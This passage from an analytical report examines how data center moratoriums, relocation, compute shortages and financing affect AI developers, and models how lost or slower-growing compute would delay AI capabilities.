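Singapore is the clearest case of relocation. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,300 megawatts, counting sites under construction and planned, according to the research firm DC Byte. Singapore had about 1,400 megawatts in operation, so Johor was on course to nearly match it.

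Regional growth therefore does not seem to have slowed for long, but the capacity that replaced Singapore's came late. Johor's boom began about two years after Singapore's pause, and only a few hundred megawatts were running there by 2024. Cheap land and power and rising demand for AI would have brought some data centers to Johor even without the pause.

Ireland's grid operator paused new data center connections around Dublin but did not cancel existing contracts. Official statistics show that data centers' share of Irish electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, as owners filled sites that already had a connection. A pause on new approvals can therefore take years to affect operating capacity. The figures do not measure how much more capacity would have been built in Dublin without the pause, or how much of that went to other European cities.

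Amsterdam's pause lasted only a year, too short to measurably affect the region. A later Dutch case shows that moving out of a city can fail. Meta planned a very large data center in Zeewolde, a small town east of Amsterdam, but dropped it in 2022 amid national opposition. The Dutch government then restricted the largest sites across most of the country.

All three cities were small parts of a world market, and companies had many other places to build. About 18 GW is due to open in Texas in 2028 alone, roughly 13 times Singapore's total capacity. Johor took demand that Singapore turned away, but no similar alternative is ready to take 18 GW at short notice.

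### Building abroad

A developer refused a site in the United States could build in another country instead. The Carnegie researchers estimate that moving to the United Arab Emirates would add no construction time, but that building in Britain or Germany would take much longer. In any of these countries, the developer would first have to find land, power and permits again.

The Gulf also became a war zone in 2026. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers there on March 1, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The strikes interrupted power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) dates the attack to March 7 and places the sites in the Emirates and Bahrain. It also reports that in April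 Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate site in the Emirates. Owners can reinforce buildings and jam drones, but Brookings doubts these defenses would reliably stop a long series of cheap attacks.

War is only one of the risks that Brookings describes. Spies or insiders could steal a model's parameters, a local government could legally demand data, and a host country could use its control over the site as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. These risks matter more for frontier training than for serving, because one site may hold the parameters of an unreleased model. Brookings does not conclude that foreign sites are unacceptable, and the paper sets out questions for later research without estimating how likely each risk is. (Google's charitable arm helps fund the project.)

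American export rules also limit how much capacity can go abroad. In 2023 the United States began requiring licenses to ship advanced AI chips to much of the Middle East. In November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for each of two state-backed companies, one in the Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. At Colossus 2, 110,000 of these chips use about 220 megawatts, so the chips in each approval would use roughly 70 megawatts. Larger sites need further licenses, so the US government partly controls how fast capacity can move to the Gulf.

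### When replacement fails

Lost capacity is easiest to replace when the developer can move the project's scarce inputs to another site. These include chips, batteries, portable turbines and many transformers. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that if a canceled project gives up an equipment order, the manufacturer passes its place to the next buyer in a queue three to four years long. The first developer falls behind, but the equipment still ends up in a data center. A grid connection cannot move, and a new one can take years, so refusing a site that already has power removes capacity that nobody can quickly replace.

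The number of places that refuse matters even more. Suppose each attempt to win approval takes 9 months and fails with probability p. After a first refusal, a developer who tries one place at a time waits on average

9/(1 − p) months

before getting approval. Developers can shorten this by pursuing several sites at once, and the chance that three independent attempts all fail is p³.

| Chance that a place refuses | Average wait after the first refusal | Chance that three attempts all fail |
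|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months | 0.1% |
| 50% | 18 months | 12.5% |
| 80% | 45 months | 51% |

Each further refusal adds little delay while refusals are rare, but much more once most places refuse. A statewide pause is worse for developers than these figures suggest, because it blocks all their sites in the state at once, so having three sites there no longer helps.

Texas has been one of the main destinations for projects that could not get built elsewhere, but it is now withholding permits too. In 2028, 18 GW of data center capacity is due to open in Texas and 44 GW in other states. If none of the Texas capacity could open that year, the other states would have to build about 40% more than planned to replace it. They would need many more gas turbines, which are already scarce.

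## What AI companies do when computing is short

An AI company that can't replace the computing it expected from a delayed data center must cut something. In the shortages of 2025 and 2026 that became public, companies limited customers' usage and paid heavily to rent more capacity, while new models kept coming out. The public record probably understates the effect on research, because outsiders can see usage limits but not canceled experiments.

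### Where the compute goes

AI developers use compute for research, for the final training runs that produce released models, and for serving those models to users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving in 2024, on top of $5 billion on research computing, which includes final training runs. Final runs took about 7% of the combined total, and other research took about 66%.

Serving models to users has since taken a larger share of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, which would mean about $8 billion each for research and serving. For Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates the cost of serving from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of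 40%, so the estimate depends on that margin being accurate.

| Developer and year | Research and training | Serving | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |

According to Epoch AI, final training runs also use only a small part of research compute at Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that spend about a tenth as much as OpenAI. A developer could therefore lose a tenth of its compute and still complete its next final run in full by dropping experiments. This would hurt the model after that, because the dropped experiments would have helped decide which methods to use in it.

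Research and serving customers increasingly compete for the same chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, measured at list prices. Running a coding agent for a researcher is the same kind of work as running a model for a customer, so a company that limits customers' use can move the freed chips straight to research.

Developers can also use more compute for training and less for serving users, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers a case in which ten times as much training compute lets a model do equally good work with a tenth of the compute per answer. A developer using 100 units for training and 1 for serving could then use 10 for each, cutting the total from 101 to 20. The product of the two amounts stays the same, so the total is lowest when they are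 equal. If only about three times as much training compute gave the same saving, the total would be lowest with twice as much compute for training as for serving.

By this logic, a company in a long shortage would eventually cut both. In a sudden shortage, it can limit customers' use within hours, but a new training plan reduces the computing needed to serve them only when the next model comes out.

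### Customers wait first

OpenAI ran short of computing when it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run AI models. The model was already finished, but because of the shortage, subscribers who paid $20 a month got it about a week after those who paid $200.

Anthropic had a longer shortage in 2026. That spring, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned to grow about tenfold during the year but was growing at a rate that could reach 80-fold, according to a *New York Times* report that Parekh quotes. Anthropic had been lowering individual subscribers' usage limits during busy hours. Then it agreed to rent Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis, which would give it 300 megawatts of computing within a month. With the new capacity, it ended the busy-hour cuts and doubled subscribers'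 five-hour usage limits for Claude Code, its programming agent, according to *Anthropic’s growth is outrunning its compute*.

In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim blames this shortage on Anthropic's underestimate of how fast demand for computing would grow. Amodei had said the company was spending somewhat less than some of its competitors. Local opposition did not cause the shortage, but a delayed data center would leave a company in much the same position, with more customers than it has the computing to serve.

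Developers seem to have rationed computing more through usage limits than through higher prices. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google match or slightly undercut one another's prices. A company that raised its prices sharply would risk losing customers to the other two, whereas a usage limit at busy hours mostly affects the heaviest users.

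Companies also cut services for reasons other than scarcity. When SpaceX reset Grok Bot, an agent that runs continuously, Elon Musk said it cost too much to serve relative to revenue. SpaceX was renting a whole data center to Anthropic at the time, so it could apparently earn more by renting out those chips than by running Grok Bot on them.

### Outbidding other users

Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs through 2029, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Reportedly Paying SpaceX $15 Billion Per Year to Keep Claude Alive*. The agreement covers all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The $15 billion a year is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects it includes a large premium.

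xAI's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic moved computing from one frontier developer to another without adding to the total. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, close to half of the computing xAI had at the end of 2025. Anthropic's customers got more service, and xAI had fewer chips for its own models until it could expand Colossus 2.

Frontier developers can also take capacity from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. The rest of the compute ran smaller companies' models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, image generators, and tools for biology and robotics. Epoch AI thinks buying by OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely reason the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in 2026.

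Suppose delays reduced the world's AI compute by 10%, but OpenAI and Anthropic paid enough to keep all the compute they had planned for. If they had planned to have a fifth of the original total, everyone else would have 12.5% less than planned. Opposition to data centers could therefore reduce total AI compute while barely affecting the most capable models.

This protection will shrink as the leaders grow. If two companies with a fifth of the world's compute quadruple their capacity every year while the total only triples, they will have about 40% of the total after two and a half years and 80% within five. They would then have few other buyers left to outbid, and would feel almost the full effect of a delay to new data centers.

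### What compute does for revenue

If serving capacity determined how much an AI company could sell, revenue would rise and fall with compute. The accounts Anthropic filed in October 2026, before its public share offering, allow a rough test of this. The table combines quarterly figures from Parekh with half-year totals from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Compute spending for the last quarter comes from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), published by Epoch AI.

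| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| April–June 2025 | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.77 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July–September 2026 | $16.8 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $0.59 |

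Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute spending rose sixfold, while its revenue rose 31-fold.

Using a larger share of compute to serve customers can't explain most of that difference. Even if Anthropic had used every chip for customers in the second quarter of 2026, serving would have cost only 48% of revenue, down from about 60% in 2025. Anthropic was earning more per chip, presumably because its models did work that customers valued more and used less compute to do it.

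In the third quarter the pattern reversed, with compute spending rising by more than 70% and revenue by 45%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown in revenue growth mainly to model quality, because users disliked several of Anthropic's releases and OpenAI's new model was impressive. Summer may also be a slow season. Anthropic may also have used much of the new capacity for research, but the accounts do not separate research from serving customers.

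A shortage of compute probably held back Anthropic's sales in the spring, when it was limiting paying customers, but competition seems to have mattered more by the summer. The claim that AI's value depends on compute supply holds for a company with customers it can't serve. More chips would help a company losing customers to a better model mainly if they went to research.

### How lost revenue reaches research

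When AI companies turn customers away, they lose revenue that could have paid for later training. At Anthropic's second-quarter rate, losing a tenth of revenue for a year would cost $4.6 billion, more than it spent on research compute in all of 2025. But the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could absorb such a loss for years without cutting any experiments. OpenAI may be less able to absorb lost revenue. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, an operating loss of $20.9 billion, according to reported accounts in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

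Companies can also offset part of the loss by raising prices. If a company has 10% less capacity but can charge 10% more for what remains, its revenue falls by only 1%.

A longer loss would first affect the next round of leases. Anthropic has committed to more than $895 billion of future spending, mostly on infrastructure, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030. Spending through 2030 would average over $100 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. In the filing, Anthropic warned that customers mostly pay for what they use, often without long contracts, while its compute commitments generally last several years. If revenue falls short, Anthropic must still pay for the capacity it has ordered and will probably order less afterwards.

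How much a funding gap limits an AI company's building depends on how willing lenders are to fill it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the financing of a $50 billion building plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion in debt, of which $34.5 billion is for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and $15.2 billion for five data centers.

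Anthropic does not borrow this money itself. For the chips, a separate company takes out the loans, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips together with Google, has agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the lenders with this protection accepted 5.75% interest, while those without it, who are also repaid last, get 8.5%.

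Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the main limit on frontier compute in the near term. The case is good evidence that lenders will fund computing well ahead of revenue, at least when Google and Broadcom share the risk. But it dates from August, and AI companies worldwide issued far less debt in September than in June. EconoTimes also cites a Reuters report that shares in three companies that rent out AI computing had fallen by more than 30% in October.

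Construction delays make this kind of borrowing more expensive. One of the five data centers, Lake Mariner, has $3.2 billion of debt at 7.75%, and its tenant pays rent on each building only once it is ready. If the whole site opened a year late, the owner would owe about $250 million in interest with no rent to cover it.

### Cheaper results and more use

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

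Better chips explain little of this fall in price, since Epoch AI finds that AI chips become only about 30% more cost-effective each year. The remaining tenfold yearly fall comes from lower profit margins, better serving software and models that need less compute. If it came entirely from using less compute, a job that needs 100 chips today would need ten next year. A shortage of data centers therefore can't keep any fixed task expensive for long.

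But people may buy more work from AI when it costs less. If a result costs a thirteenth as much and customers buy 13 times as many, total spending stays the same. If they buy more than that, spending rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that use is growing faster than the cost of compute is falling, so the industry still can't buy enough compute to meet demand.

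OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August, according to Epoch AI (2026). If the price of an unchanged result was falling 13-fold a year, customers' spending in August could have bought about 17 times as many of the same results as their spending at the start of the year. Instead, customers mostly used the savings to attempt harder work with newer models, including agents that run for hours.

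Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, after accounting for memory and the links between chips, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Rental prices rose anyway, so demand must have grown even faster. When some users can pay much more than others, a shortage will mostly displace the work that is worth least to its buyers.

### China's shortage of chips

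China is the closest case of a lasting compute shortage. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since October 2022. Buildings are less of a problem, since China has more than 24 GW of data centers, compared with 56 GW in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). An American moratorium on data centers would instead leave companies with chips they have nowhere to run, but in both cases developers have less compute.

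Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is one of the main obstacles. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They identified cooling units on satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the chips could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated Horinger's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval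 from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, an American site, has about 14 times the central estimate and about eight times the top of the range.

Computing is expensive in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that Huawei's site has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Both the cost and the electricity use per H100-equivalent are more than twice those at Colossus 2.

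These gaps in compute can be turned into years by asking how long the American side took to grow by the same factor.

| Comparison | Gap | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger and Colossus 2 | 14-fold | 2 years, at fourfold growth a year |
| Huawei's and Nvidia's output | 25-fold | 3.5 years, at 2.5-fold growth a year |
| Training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4 | 50-fold | 3 years, since the largest runs passed V4-Pro's level in early 2023 |
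| Best open-weight model and best closed models on hacking skills | – | 6–7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI, which found that GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, scored about as well at hacking as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Chinese developers seem to be years behind in compute but only months behind in capability. This comparison is imperfect because hacking is a single skill and Z.ai may have used more compute than DeepSeek, but these errors would have to be very large to explain the difference between the two lags.

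### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese companies use more compute than China's own chips provide, because they also rent capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is twelve times Horinger's capacity. It also exceeds the total capacity of all the 910C chips, Huawei's main AI chip at the time, sold by March, which was roughly 690,000 H100-equivalents.

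Smuggled Nvidia chips add an unknown amount to China's computing power, and legal sales could add far more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting 3 million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Distillation also gives Chinese developers some of the benefit of compute that American companies have already used. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on answers from OpenAI's models. It is hard to measure how much of the gap distillation closes, because developers rarely disclose using it.

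Published research also helps, and just knowing that an idea works can spare a developer many failed experiments. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later and published its method. Experiments and other unreleased work took about two thirds of OpenAI's compute in 2024, so a developer that can skip the failed experiments avoids using much of the compute the leader needed.

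For these reasons, the Chinese case probably understates what a shortage would do to the leading American companies. They have nobody ahead of them to copy, so they would have to run the experiments themselves or wait. If a shortage slowed the American companies, it would probably slow Chinese developers too, because they would have fewer new methods to copy and weaker models to learn from.

Chinese developers also seem to prioritize training over serving. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia and use them for serving, with no current plans to train on them. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

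A computing shortage may affect sales more than capability. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Part of that gap is probably due to their low prices and free model downloads rather than a shortage of chips.

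## How much later capabilities arrive when computing grows more slowly

If AI developers permanently lose a tenth of their computing, every later capability arrives about 40 days late. If the growth rate of computing halves, every later capability takes twice as long to arrive. Both results assume that computing otherwise grows 2.6-fold a year and that AI progress depends entirely on that growth. The second assumption is disputed because better methods also drive progress, and researchers disagree about how much computing it takes to find and use them.

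### From compute to longer tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in computing would delay AI capabilities. It measures capability by METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

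Their first assumption is that the time horizon (Y) depends on training compute (C) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A):

Y = F(A × C)

Doubling the methods' efficiency therefore has the same effect as doubling compute. F can be almost any smooth function at this stage.

The second assumption is that researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, which use compute of their own (E):

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

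The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A larger λ means that extra experiments speed up research more. A larger β means that improvements become harder to find as methods get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, efficiency settles into steady growth too, at a rate that keeps this ratio constant:

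growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

These growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale. Halving a rate of 2.6-fold a year gives 1.6-fold a year, because two years at 1.6-fold produce the same total growth as one year at 2.6-fold.

If training and experiments each take a constant share of compute, both grow as fast as the total. The two assumptions then combine into

growth of Y = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

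where e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.454, so ten times the training compute with unchanged methods makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. A separate estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. With these values, the horizon should grow 0.89 times as fast as compute. OpenAI's horizon and its research compute did grow at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

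The team infers from these two steady trends that e has been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. But two quantities can grow steadily over the same years without one causing the other. OpenAI's staff, for example, also grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The model assumes that compute, not researchers' time, limits the discovery of better methods.

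### The test on Llama and Qwen

If e is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line for models built with the same methods, with the same slope for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They measured Llama's horizon on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated Qwen's from its scores on other benchmarks.

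A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R-squared of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, perhaps because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with the fewest tokens per parameter. The team used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute a well-proportioned training run would have needed to reach the same loss. With that adjustment, the R-squared rose to 0.949.

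A curve that flattens as compute increases fitted even better, at 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that extra compute has diminishing returns, because it comes from only two families of models.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't always represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models crossed this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, going from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so some of the rapid growth in those years probably came from the way the horizon is measured. Outside the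 range of 2 to 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, which makes the assumption more reasonable for today's longer horizons.

### The delay from a one-off loss

Suppose computing capacity falls a fraction x below its trend and then grows as fast as before. Progress is late by the time capacity takes to grow back to where it would have been:

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − x))/ln(G)

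G is the factor by which capacity grows each year. The uncertain numbers e and λ/β cancel out, because they affect the loss and the later growth equally.

| Share of capacity lost | Capacity doubles every year | Capacity grows 2.6-fold | Capacity grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11 days | 8 days | 5 days |
| 10% | 55 days | 40 days | 28 days |
| 25% | 5 months | 110 days | 76 days |
| 50% | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |

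The delay is the same for every later milestone, and it shrinks if the company makes up the missing capacity.

About half of the delay appears at once, because training runs are smaller. The rest builds up as the company runs fewer experiments and finds fewer improvements. A company can therefore reduce the delay by cutting experiments instead of training runs. If training takes a tenth of research compute and the company takes the whole 10% cut from experiments, the eventual delay is about 22 days.

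One gigawatt in New York is 2% of the capacity due to open worldwide in 2027 and a smaller share of all capacity, so losing it would delay AI by less than 8 days. Losing the 2.3 GW that local moratoriums have so far put behind schedule would delay AI by less than 20 days. These estimates apply if companies replace none of the lost capacity and frontier developers bear a proportionate share of the loss.

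### The delay from slower growth

If opposition removed a tenth of new capacity every year, rather than once, later milestones would be delayed by more. When capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, developers add 1.6 units for every unit they started with. Losing a tenth of those additions would reduce growth to 2.44-fold a year, and every milestone would take about 7% longer to reach. A capability due in one year would arrive 26 days late, and one due in four years about three and a half months late.

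Halving the growth rate takes a much larger reduction. Capacity would grow only 1.6-fold a year, which means losing about 62% of the first year's planned additions. A capability due in one year would then take two, and one due in four years would take eight.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With this slowdown, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend continued. An 80% success rate on these tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend.

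The delay is longer for the higher success rate because models reach it later, so more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth slows. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays further. With the flattening curve, the team found that week-long tasks at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late, compared with two in the main forecast.

### What has happened since the forecast

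Progress has been much faster than in either version of that forecast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The best public models have reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At the current pace, they would reach a working month of 167 hours in September 2027. Even if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, they would reach it in mid-2028.

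The next table compares a one-off loss with a lasting slowdown, starting from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. It assumes that the horizon grows in proportion to compute from then on.

| 50% time horizon | Current pace | Capacity 10% below trend | Growth of computing halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week, 40 hours | January 2027 | 40 days later | March 2027 |
| One working month, 167 hours | September 2027 | 40 days later | June 2028 |
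| One working year, 2,000 hours | October 2028 | 40 days later | August 2030 |

The horizon is now doubling faster than the model predicts, which casts doubt on the model as well as its forecast dates. With e and λ/β at the values above and compute growing 2.6-fold a year, the horizon should double every ten months or so. Frontier developers have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, and each dollar buys about 30% more computing every year. Even at that rate of growth, the model gives a doubling time of nearly six months. Either something besides the amount of compute has sped up progress, or compute has become more effective.

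One possible explanation for the fast pace is reinforcement learning (RL). After METR revised its estimates in January, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, had already put growth at tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL used a large share of developers' compute. Until then, a company can increase RL much faster than its total compute by moving chips from other uses. If that explanation is right, the fast pace is temporary, and once companies have moved most of the chips they can spare, progress will depend more closely on new computing.

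Part of the acceleration may come from the choice of tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a larger set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take. Epoch AI also found faster progress on three measures of capability, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics. A doubling time of 3.6 months may not apply to work that is harder to check.

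### How much progress depends on compute

Some improvements would come without more chips, because extra staff, better data or an unexpected idea can raise efficiency. The delays shrink in proportion to the share of progress that doesn't depend on growing compute.

| Share of progress that depends on growing compute | Delay from losing 10% of capacity | Wait for a capability due in 4 years if growth of computing halves |
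|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 days | 8 years |
| 90% | 36 days | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 20 days | 5.3 years |
| 25% | 10 days | 4.6 years |

When Whitfill and colleagues include human researchers, their own estimate is close to the second row. They gave labor about two thirds of the weight in research and compute one third, and assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing at its usual rate. Halving the growth of compute then slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Labor makes little difference because it contributes only through research, while compute also determines the size of training runs.

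The share is probably lower for a developer that can copy the leaders' methods, as Chinese companies do. The model therefore fits the frontier as a whole better than it fits a single company.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Capabilities depend more on computing if better methods work only in large training runs. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues treated efficiency as improving with time, whatever the size of the run. On that basis, methods became an estimated 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without each of the period's main inventions.

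Most of the inventions saved less than half the compute. Together they had the same effect as using 7.9 times as much compute, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7 times. Even with published estimates added for inventions the study didn't test, the total gain that could be explained in small models was less than 100-fold.

The team then compared Transformers of increasing size with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target for the loss to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of compute gave a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between parameters and training text, based on the Chinchilla results, added a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gain that the team could explain, and the benefit of each grows with the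 size of the training run.

These results are the most direct evidence for Ho's view that growth in compute can look like better methods. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could therefore substantially slow progress in methods. Researchers would also find it harder to recognize good ideas, because an invention that matters at a large scale may look useless in a small experiment. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem, that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

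The evidence is thin for such a strong conclusion. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates from them to about 100,000 times as much compute. The experiments did not test better data or reinforcement learning. A small error in the LSTM's slope would also greatly change the 352-fold figure.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that some methods need scale but thinks the effect is small over the periods that matter. The essay illustrates this with an invented example in which a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should test the 2026 methods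 at 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

In this example, freezing compute would slow the yearly improvement in methods by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale. That is far less than Gundlach and colleagues' 88% might suggest, because they compare today's methods with those of 2012, and compute has grown enormously since then. Davidson compares each year's methods with the previous year's. His comparison is more relevant to a data center delay of a year or two, but only AI companies have the data to make it with real numbers, which the essay calls on them to publish.

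### How much compute a discovery takes

Researchers also need compute to find new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute was used to develop 36 pretraining inventions found in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the inventions took almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing some of them required many chips at once.

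About half of the inventions would still have been possible if no researcher had been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. A moratorium on data centers would restrict compute much less than either of those two limits.

However, among inventions that took a significant amount of computing, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continued, a typical one would take 10^24 FLOP in 2028. Even that is a small fraction of the computing used in a frontier training run, so a large developer that lost a tenth of its chips could still run any single experiment, but it would run fewer of them. The growth may partly reflect supply, because researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments.

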